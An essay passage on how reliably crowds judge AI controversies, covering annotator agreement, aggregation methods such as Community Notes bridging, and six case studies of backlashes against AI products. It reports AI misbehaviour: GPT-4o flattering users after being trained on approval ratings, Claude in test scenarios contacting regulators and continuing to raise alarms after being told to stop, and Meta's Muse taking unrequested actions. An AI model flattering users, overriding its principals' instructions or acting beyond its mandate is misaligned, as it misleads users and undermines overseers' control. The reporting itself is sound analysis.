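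Agreement improves when the question is narrow. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether an answer committed one specific violation, and two of the three pairs agreed on 83 and 97 percent of cases. Similarly, a member of the public judging the lock-picking refusal could answer "Does this sentence of the policy forbid explaining how a pin-tumbler lock works?" more reliably than "Did the chatbot break its rules?"

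People may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human annotators with three AI models that read the same written definitions of harmful requests. The models were unanimous more often in all three categories tested. One reason was that the people filed conversations under a related category, such as financial harm, instead of judging them against the definition they had. Unanimous models can still all be wrong, especially if they learned from similar data.

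### Experts with a rubric

Experts might do better than paid labelers, so Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, 2026) tried to make political neutrality as easy to judge as possible. They interviewed senior specialists, turned their reasoning into a flowchart with examples of passes and failures, and revised the instructions where people disagreed. Under this rubric, a model is neutral if it argues for one side at the user's request, but not if it refuses to. Two other experts then separately labeled about 160 answers.

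When the experts judged whether an answer was neutral, their agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, which means they disagreed 28 percent as often as expected by chance. About 60 percent of the answers failed, which implies that the experts disagreed on roughly one answer in eight. For the direction of an answer's lean, alpha was 0.65, just under the researchers' minimum of 0.67. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true values could be above or below that minimum.

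Most of the paper's authors, including Hall, are affiliated with Forum AI, a company that builds automated evaluators from expert judgment. They therefore had reason to hope for high agreement, which makes the modest figures more believable. Lawyers who specialize in regulation had similar difficulty agreeing in *AIReg-Bench* (2025), where they scored how well excerpts of technical documentation complied with articles of the EU's AI Act. Their alpha was 0.65, and it rose to 0.79 without two annotators who were consistently lenient or harsh.

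| Judges | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three paid raters (Ahmed and colleagues) | Did the answer comply with this statement of the Model Spec? | Kappa 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02 |
| Annotators (*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*) | Did the agent follow the policy? | 65 to 74% of cases |
| Two pairs of annotators (*EUDAIMONIA*) | Did the answer commit this violation? | 83% and 97% of cases (kappa 0.63 and 0.93) |
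| Specialists in regulation (*AIReg-Bench*) | How likely is compliance with this article? | Alpha 0.65 |
| Two experts (Goldfarb and colleagues) | Was the answer neutral? | Alpha 0.72 |
| The same two experts | Which way did it lean? | Alpha 0.65 |

Kappa and alpha are comparable with each other, but not with raw percentages, which luck inflates.

Judges can be competent even if they don't always agree. If two people are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 70 percent of cases, each would be right about 82 percent of the time. A majority of 11 such judges would be right about 99 percent of the time, so 11 people who separately read the policy and the whole lock-picking conversation could outperform a thread of thousands. This calculation may overestimate their accuracy, because two people who both tend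 to call everything compliant will also agree often. The best argument for asking separate readers is that their judgments are worth combining, and there are better ways to combine them than a majority vote.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed one such method in *Nature* in 2017, for questions where only a minority may know the right answer. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is not the most popular.

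One of their examples is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people say yes, because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people predicted.

The lock-picking refusal could work the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, it is common knowledge that 90 percent of viewers think "breach" when a refusal breaches the policy, and that 65 percent think so when it doesn't, because cropped screenshots are misleading. Suppose also that breach and no breach are equally likely beforehand. A majority then says "breach" in both cases, so the majority verdict doesn't help tell them apart.

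A viewer who thinks the refusal was a breach is only 58 percent sure, since 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.65) = 0.58. Weighting the 90 and 65 percent shares by that probability, this viewer predicts that about 80 percent of people will say "breach". A viewer who thinks it wasn't a breach puts the chance of one at 22 percent and predicts about 71 percent. Because each viewer is unsure, every prediction falls between 65 and 90 percent. The real share is one of those two figures, so it will be above the average prediction if the refusal was a breach and below it if it wasn't.

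| | Share saying "breach" | Average prediction | Majority's verdict | Surprisingly popular verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal was a breach | 90% | 79% | Breach | Breach |
| The refusal complied | 65% | 76% | Breach | No breach |

The observer doesn't need to know the figures of 90 and 65 percent, because people's predictions provide enough information about them. A majority vote could not have distinguished the two cases, however many people voted.

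Prelec and his colleagues tested the method on American state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made about 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. These questions had known answers, and the people answering them had no stake in the result. If a chatbot's critics understood the method, they could cheat by voting "breach" and predicting that few people would do the same, which would make their verdict look surprisingly popular.

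The method also can't recover what a cropped screenshot left out, and it needs predictions that a backlash doesn't provide. A company or newspaper could collect them by asking a few hundred randomly chosen users for a verdict and a prediction before showing them the replies.

### Bridging in Community Notes

Community Notes, which requires users with diverse views to agree before a correction appears on X, takes a different approach that its designers call bridging. Users rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The published algorithm then assumes that each rating is roughly

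baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings users have given. It has no labels for who is on the left or the right, and assigns similar viewpoint numbers to people who have tended to rate the same notes alike. A penalty on large numbers, heavier for helpfulness than for viewpoint, leads the algorithm to attribute a note's high ratings to shared viewpoint wherever it can. Only the remaining support counts as helpfulness, and a note normally appears once its helpfulness reaches about 0.40.

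Imagine two notes under the lock-picking screenshot, rated by critics of the company (viewpoint +1) and its defenders (viewpoint −1). Note A says that the chatbot broke its rules. Note B quotes the relevant passage and points out that the screenshot omits the earlier messages. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the baseline is 0.20, all raters are equally lenient and there is no penalty. (These figures are invented too.)

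| | Critics' average | Defenders' average | Plain average, with nine critics per defender | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Note A would win a headcount because critics outnumber defenders in the thread, but the algorithm would publish only Note B. Another thousand critics would raise Note A's plain average a little without changing its helpfulness score of 0.30. An angry majority, or an operator with 200 accounts, therefore loses much of the advantage it would have in an ordinary count.

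Some evidence suggests that the notes it selects are accurate. Matthew Allen, Nimit Desai and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024 that 97.5 percent of a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Stray and colleagues also cite recent work showing that a similarly partisan process is effective in crowdsourced fact-checking. Their own measure of neutrality relies on the same idea, looking for the answer that both sides approve of most and about equally.

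The system's main weakness is that most proposed notes never reach the threshold, and a correct note can fail because one camp won't accept it. Gathering ratings from both sides can also take too long for a note to affect a two-day backlash. The algorithm rates notes only as helpful or unhelpful, so a note that says "this was a breach" still depends on somebody having checked the conversation against the policy.

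## How past AI backlashes held up when checked

Survey participants judge answers that nobody has told them to be angry about. To learn how well crowds judge answers that have already gone viral, the obvious step is to look at famous backlashes and ask what people claimed, what evidence they shared, who checked it and what they found.

Angry crowds usually claim both that there was a fault and that they know its cause. Under the lock-picking screenshot, for example, people said "it refused a question it should have answered" and "the company thinks its customers are burglars." A fault is behavior that was wrong by a standard the developer or an outside checker accepts, even if no written rule forbade it. Onlookers can often see a fault in the output, but they can rarely see its cause, which may lie in the training, in hidden instructions or in what somebody at the company intended.

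### Faults that anyone could see

Google gave its chatbot Gemini a new image generator in early February 2024. Within three weeks the tool had gone viral for historically inaccurate pictures that often played down or left out white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* describes complaints from some users that the tool had an anti-white bias. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22.

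The evidence in the Gemini case was fairly strong. Viewers could tell from the picture alone that a historical scene had the wrong people in it, without knowing Google's rules. A cropped image could still hide that the user had asked for a mixed cast, but anyone with access to Gemini could try a similar prompt and see the result.

Google acknowledged the fault within days. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive" and that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one. He gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world, but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless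 prompts.

Whether this confirms an "anti-white bias" depends on whether the phrase refers to the pattern in the pictures or to a motive. Raghavan conceded much of the charge about the pattern, and his account shows that it came from a deliberate adjustment, not random error. He denied the motive, but we have only Google's word for that, and Google had good reason to blame poor tuning. He also judged the images by what Google had wanted, not by a rule it had written down beforehand, so his post shows more clearly that the product was faulty than that it broke a rule.

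The evidence about xAI's Grok, which also answers questions on X, was better still. For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok's replies brought up "white genocide" in South Africa whatever the question. One request came from a baseball podcast's account and asked for a shortstop's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Grok posts these replies publicly, directly below the question, so people could check them without relying on screenshots. SpaceDaily reports that Grok began deleting the replies after the backlash, which left people who arrived later with less evidence.

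xAI published its explanation the next day. Gizmodo quotes it as saying that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question, at about 3:15 in the morning. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which violated xAI's internal policies. If so, the replies were breaches in the strict sense, although outsiders could not read those policies.

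Grok had already replied to a user who asked about the obsession that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. A chatbot's account of its own behavior is normally poor evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason without access to the real one. In this case xAI confirmed the instruction and disputed only whether the company had approved it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had circumvented its code review.

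There are grounds to doubt xAI's claim that the change was "unauthorized". Musk had previously accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025), and it did not say what had happened to the staff responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. None of this shows that the order came from the top. The people who said "xAI told it to" were right about the mechanism, but nobody outside the company has been able to check who was responsible.

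### Ratings that favored flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. Techyes reports that users complained the model now agreed with them constantly, even in potentially harmful situations. Sam Altman conceded that it had become "too sycophant-y and annoying". In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user protested that ChatGPT called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

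This is the best-confirmed breach of the six cases. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its Model Spec, published before the update, explicitly discourages this kind of flattery. In the same post, OpenAI is unusually frank about how the update got through.

OpenAI had run its usual checks. Automated tests of the model's behavior generally gave good results, but none measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares ratings and patterns of use among users given different versions, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said it felt "slightly off" and worried mostly about its tone and style. OpenAI trusted the test results over these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

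The users in the A/B test came close to the independence that the jury theorem assumes. As far as anyone knows, they rated answers in their own chats, without seeing other people's ratings or having an audience to please. Their judgments still favored the wrong version, and collecting more of them would have made things worse by making OpenAI more confident in a misleading result. If 52 percent of users prefer the flattering version (an invented figure), a test with 10,000 comparisons will give it an average lead of 400. If users were evenly split, a lead that large would appear only about once in 30,000 tests.

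The ratings probably went wrong in two ways. First, users rated whether they liked a reply, while OpenAI needed to know whether the model was behaving as the Spec required. The two usually match, but people can like a flattering reply that violates the Spec. Second, people have trouble noticing flattery aimed at themselves. Somebody who reads that his business idea is brilliant may agree. If that is common, the chance that a user marks down a flattering reply could easily be below one half, and by Condorcet's theorem a larger group would then be more likely to reach the wrong majority verdict.

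A screenshot removes that second problem, because the people looking at it are not the ones being praised. They also had more evidence than the people who see the lock-picking screenshot, since each of them could describe a mediocre plan to ChatGPT and see how it responded. The crowd could therefore draw on thousands of separate pieces of evidence, like Dietrich and List's imaginary jury. Time may have mattered too, because praise that is pleasant at first may become irritating within days. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

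The complaints were valuable because each contained an example OpenAI could compare with its own rule, not because they showed what most users thought. If the A/B test was representative, most users may have liked the flattering version, and the people who complained may have been a minority, while those who disagreed saw no reason to post. A few staff who knew the Spec well had also sensed the problem before the launch. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the public complaints from that of the usage data and private feedback it was watching that weekend, so the outcry may deserve only part of the credit.

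The crowd did less well at explaining the flattery. The user on the forum called it "manipulation". In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training, and that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. This supports the suspicion that the model had learned to seek approval, but not that OpenAI wanted it to flatter people. The update wasn't the whole cause. Techyes mentions a *Rolling Stone* report on people whose relatives believed they had "awakened" a chatbot that endorsed their religious delusions, and some of these cases were from before the update. OpenAI admits that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

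### Two complaints about Claude

The outcry over Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 began with a description of a test rather than a user's complaint about a bad answer. Anthropic (2025) released the model with a system card, a long report on safety testing. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at the company, then wrote on X that if the model thought someone was doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press or regulators or try to lock the person out of their systems. BGR, which reproduces the post, says people were most upset by this supposed tendency to "rat".

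Bowman deleted the post. He wrote that others were taking it out of context, that the behavior was not a new feature, and that it was "not possible in normal usage". It had appeared in testing, when the model had unlimited access to tools and was prompted in an unusual way. VentureBeat quotes one critic who called some statements by Claude's safety staff "absolutely crazy", and reports that the revised posts did not persuade doubters that their data would be safe.

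Here the crowd claimed too much. Ordinary users had no reason to think Claude would email the police about them, and the crowd had seen no real conversation where it did so. The people who called the whole story nonsense were also wrong, because outsiders later reproduced the behavior. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* describes SnitchBench, a test that gives a model evidence of fraud and an email tool. When the software developer Simon Willison ran it, he found that "pretty much all" of the models would report the fraud. So the behavior is real under these conditions and isn't unique to Anthropic's models, which weakens the theory that the company had built an informer.

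Later research by Anthropic suggests the same. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which the company was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the alarm and kept raising it after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau adds that researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, so it is uncertain what they prove about ordinary use.

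The complaint about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was almost the reverse, since it concerned a deliberate change that users could not see. Anthropic had added safeguards that restricted the use of Fable 5 for developing frontier language models, and people who ran into them could not tell. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic first defended this by saying it avoided helping the people most willing to violate its terms. It later promised to make the safeguards visible, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right."

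A crowd can't easily prove that a model has a hidden restriction, because users can only post weak answers, which might equally come from a model that is bad at the task. In this case Anthropic settled the matter by confirming that the safeguards existed. But the model had done what Anthropic wanted, so the apology confirms a complaint about Anthropic's policy, not a breach by the model. It would be wrong to record the case as "crowd accuses Claude of misbehaving, company apologizes".

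### The child in the back seat

In early September 2026, Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and one of her daughters singing in the car. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that Meta's AI displayed the suggested question "Who's the child passenger?" under the video on Facebook. When Robins clicked on it, the AI named both of her daughters, apparently by combining her page with old posts from relatives, including grandparents. It then suggested questions about the girls' ages and where Robins lived.

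Robins had a few hundred followers when she described this in a second video, according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026). The video got more than 5.6 million views, according to Tech Times UK's *'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?'* (2026), which cites *The Sun*. She also gave Harrison Dupré screenshots of the suggested questions. Meta said it had "missed the mark", Robins should not have received the prompts, and it had fixed the problem.

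The fault is therefore well established, but two of the claims that spread with it are not. Robins said that the AI had shown her a photograph she believed she had deleted years ago, and added that she didn't pretend to know how the system worked. The photograph could equally have come from a copy on a relative's page, and nobody seems to have established which it was. She also said that the AI "pieced together my information to show people where I live". Meta told Yahoo Tech that the feature draws only on information that the person asking can already see. Robins was asking from her own account, which had access to her own posts and probably her family's, so a stranger might have received a much less detailed answer. A quick test from a stranger's account would have settled this.

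There is better evidence for the wider suspicion that Meta's systems build profiles of people. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that internal instructions direct Muse, Meta's new personal assistant, to map its users and their contacts, including people who don't use it. Muse is a different feature from the questions under Robins's video, but the report makes her general worry look more reasonable than Meta's brief reply did.

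### The six cases compared

| Case | Alleged fault | Finding on the fault | Crowd's explanation | Finding on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, February 2024 | Historically wrong images of people | Google confirmed it | Anti-white bias | Google had tuned for diversity but denied any intent to exclude |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery | OpenAI confirmed it as contrary to the Model Spec | Manipulation | Training on user ratings contributed; no evidence of intent |
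| Grok, May 2025 | Replies about "white genocide" | xAI confirmed it as contrary to its policies | xAI told it to | There was an instruction; who wrote it is unknown |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Reports its users | Found only in tests with special access and prompts | A feature for informing on users | Anthropic denied it; other models do the same |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden limits on AI development | Anthropic confirmed them, as its own policy | Anthropic kept quiet on purpose | Anthropic conceded this and gave its reasons |
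| Meta AI, September 2026 | Personal questions about children | Meta confirmed it | Profiling, with deleted photos | Relatives' posts apparently supplied the details; the deleted photo is unverified |

Where crowds gave several explanations at once, the table records the one that seems to have been most prominent. There was a fault in five of the six cases, but the explanation held up completely only for Fable 5, where the complaint was about the secrecy itself. In the other cases with a fault, people noticed something real and then assumed a cause based on what they already thought about the company.

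The critics had evidence only of what the system produced. A thousand more screenshots of Gemini's pictures would have made the fault more certain without showing why Google had tuned the model that way. The same would apply to the lock-picking refusal. If the company admitted that the chatbot should have answered, the man who posted the screenshot would be right about the refusal, but he would have no more evidence than before that the company regards its customers as burglars.

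### What a company's concession is worth

Most of the findings in the table rest on the companies' own statements. People tend to treat a company's apology as settling the matter, because the company knows its own system best and admitting fault hurts the company. But a company can also apologize to end the backlash.

Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence. An apology multiplies the odds of a breach by the chance that the company would apologize after a breach, divided by the chance that it would apologize without one. Suppose a backlash has a 40 percent probability of concerning a real breach. A company under little pressure might apologize for 60 percent of breaches and 5 percent of compliant outputs. Its apology would multiply the odds by 12 and raise the probability to 89 percent. Under heavy pressure, it might apologize for 90 percent of breaches and 60 percent of compliant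 outputs, since explaining a sensible rule to a furious public is harder than saying sorry. Its apology would then multiply the odds by only 1.5 and raise the probability to 50 percent. These numbers are made up, but an apology is certainly weaker evidence of a breach when the company is more likely to apologize without one.

Lawsuits can put pressure on companies, as public backlash does. After the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements its AI had made about him, the company's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, publicly apologized and admitted that Meta's earlier fix had not dealt with the underlying problem, according to The Hill's *Meta executive apologizes after conservative activist Robby Starbuck sues*. This is a reason to be cautious when a company says it has fixed an issue, as Meta told Robins. Removing a suggested question doesn't necessarily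 stop the AI from answering it if someone types it in.

Withdrawing a product also doesn't settle whether its critics were right. Lacsina reports in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* that Meta removed an AI feature from Instagram in July 2026 after privacy concerns and criticism spread across social media. The removal is good evidence that the feature had become a liability, but a company would also remove a liability that worked exactly as designed.

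Companies sometimes describe their own rules as a breach of their rules. Reuters reported that a Meta document setting standards for its chatbots allowed them to have sexually suggestive conversations with children. Meta spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by Common Dreams, said the examples in question were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. He did not say that Meta had also changed a passage permitting statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. A chatbot that held such a conversation with a child would have been following its developer's standards. The more natural reading is that Meta had bad rules and disowned them after Reuters exposed them, but someone who relied on Stone's remark would conclude that the model had misbehaved.

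Still, some concessions deserve a good deal of trust. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update "relatively thin" but compared its second, longer account to a good postmortem of an outage. The longer account is credible mainly because it includes details OpenAI could have left out. Nobody outside the company had known that its testers felt uneasy, and the admission made OpenAI look worse. Anthropic's confirmation that Fable 5 had hidden safeguards is credible for the same reason.

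A single statement can also combine an embarrassing admission with a claim that shifts the blame. xAI admitted that Grok's prompt had contained a political instruction, but added that the change was unauthorized, which needs separate evidence. xAI did begin to publish Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could check the instructions from then on. The published prompts were useful in July 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and xAI removed another directive from the prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But outsiders can't tell from them who made the change that xAI called unauthorized.

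### Why six famous cases give no error rate

Six cases would be too few to show how often crowds are right, even if they had been drawn at random. Five of the six involved a fault, which is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 36 percent to over 99 percent. The rate also depends on what counts as being right. Companies said the behavior had broken existing rules only in the GPT-4o and Grok cases, and two in six is compatible with any rate from about 4 to 78 percent.

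These cases are famous partly because of how they ended, so they are not a random sample of backlashes. When a company apologizes, pauses a feature or reverses an update, journalists get a second story and later writers get a clear example. When a backlash is wrong, the company often says nothing and people move on. Suppose 40 of every 100 backlashes concern a real fault. If half of those 40 become well known but only 5 percent of the other 60 do, there will be 23 famous backlashes, and 20 of them, or 87 percent, will have been right. Anyone who studied only the famous ones would put the crowd's accuracy at 87 percent, more than twice the true 40 percent.

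The bias could run the other way in some cases, because a crowd's spectacular mistake can also make a good story. Companies also influence which cases become public. The public learned about Claude's whistleblowing because Anthropic had published a 120-page safety report, and Fortune (2025) asked whether the reaction would discourage other developers from being as open. If it does, a growing share of the cases that reach the public will come from leaks and accidents.

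Databases of AI incidents don't reliably show how often crowds are right. The OECD's monitor compiles incidents from news articles, so it presumably favors stories that journalists liked. Its entry on Robins, *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children* (2026), is labeled as AI-generated. The entry states as fact that the prompts revealed deleted photos, though Robins only believed this and no check had confirmed it. A researcher who counted such entries would be treating some of the crowd's claims as their own confirmation.

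### What an unbiased sample would require

To estimate the share of backlashes in which the crowd was right, a researcher would have to define a backlash before looking at any cases. The definition might be 1,000 posts within three days that condemn the same output. The researcher would then record every case on a platform that meets the definition, before anybody knows how it will turn out, and draw a random sample from that list without regard to news coverage. About 100 settled cases would be enough to estimate the share to within ten percentage points.

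Checking each case would require turning the crowd's complaint into a question with a definite answer. For the lock-picking example, the question could be "Did the refusal of this request, in this conversation, break the version of the policy then in force?" At least two people should answer it independently, using the full conversation and the policy, without knowing how large the backlash was or what the company said about it. The crowd's explanation for the behavior needs its own question and different evidence, such as a log of prompt changes or notes on a training run. Posts that only criticize the policy should be counted separately.

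That evidence is hard to get. Grok's public replies are easy to examine, but most chatbot conversations are private, and only the user or the company can supply them. If researchers drop the cases they can't settle, the sample becomes biased again, since a user may be least willing to release the conversations that weaken the complaint. Researchers should instead report the range of possible breach rates. Suppose they sample 100 backlashes, settle 60 and find a breach in 30 of those. The rate among the settled cases is 50 percent, but the rate among all 100 could be anything from 30 percent, if none of the other 40 were breaches, to 70 percent, if all of them were.

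A developer could narrow that range by agreeing to let an independent reviewer see the conversation, with the user's consent, whenever a backlash meets the definition. It would have to agree before it knew which cases would embarrass it. TIME's look at Muse's instructions provided better evidence than angry posts could, but leaks are a poor substitute for independent review because reporters see only what their sources choose to show them.

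The study would also need outputs that caused no backlash, because a sample of backlashes leaves out the faults that the public missed. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* described posts by Meta employees about actions that Muse had taken without being asked. The employees were concerned that Muse might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. If they were right, the affected users may not have known they had anything to complain about.
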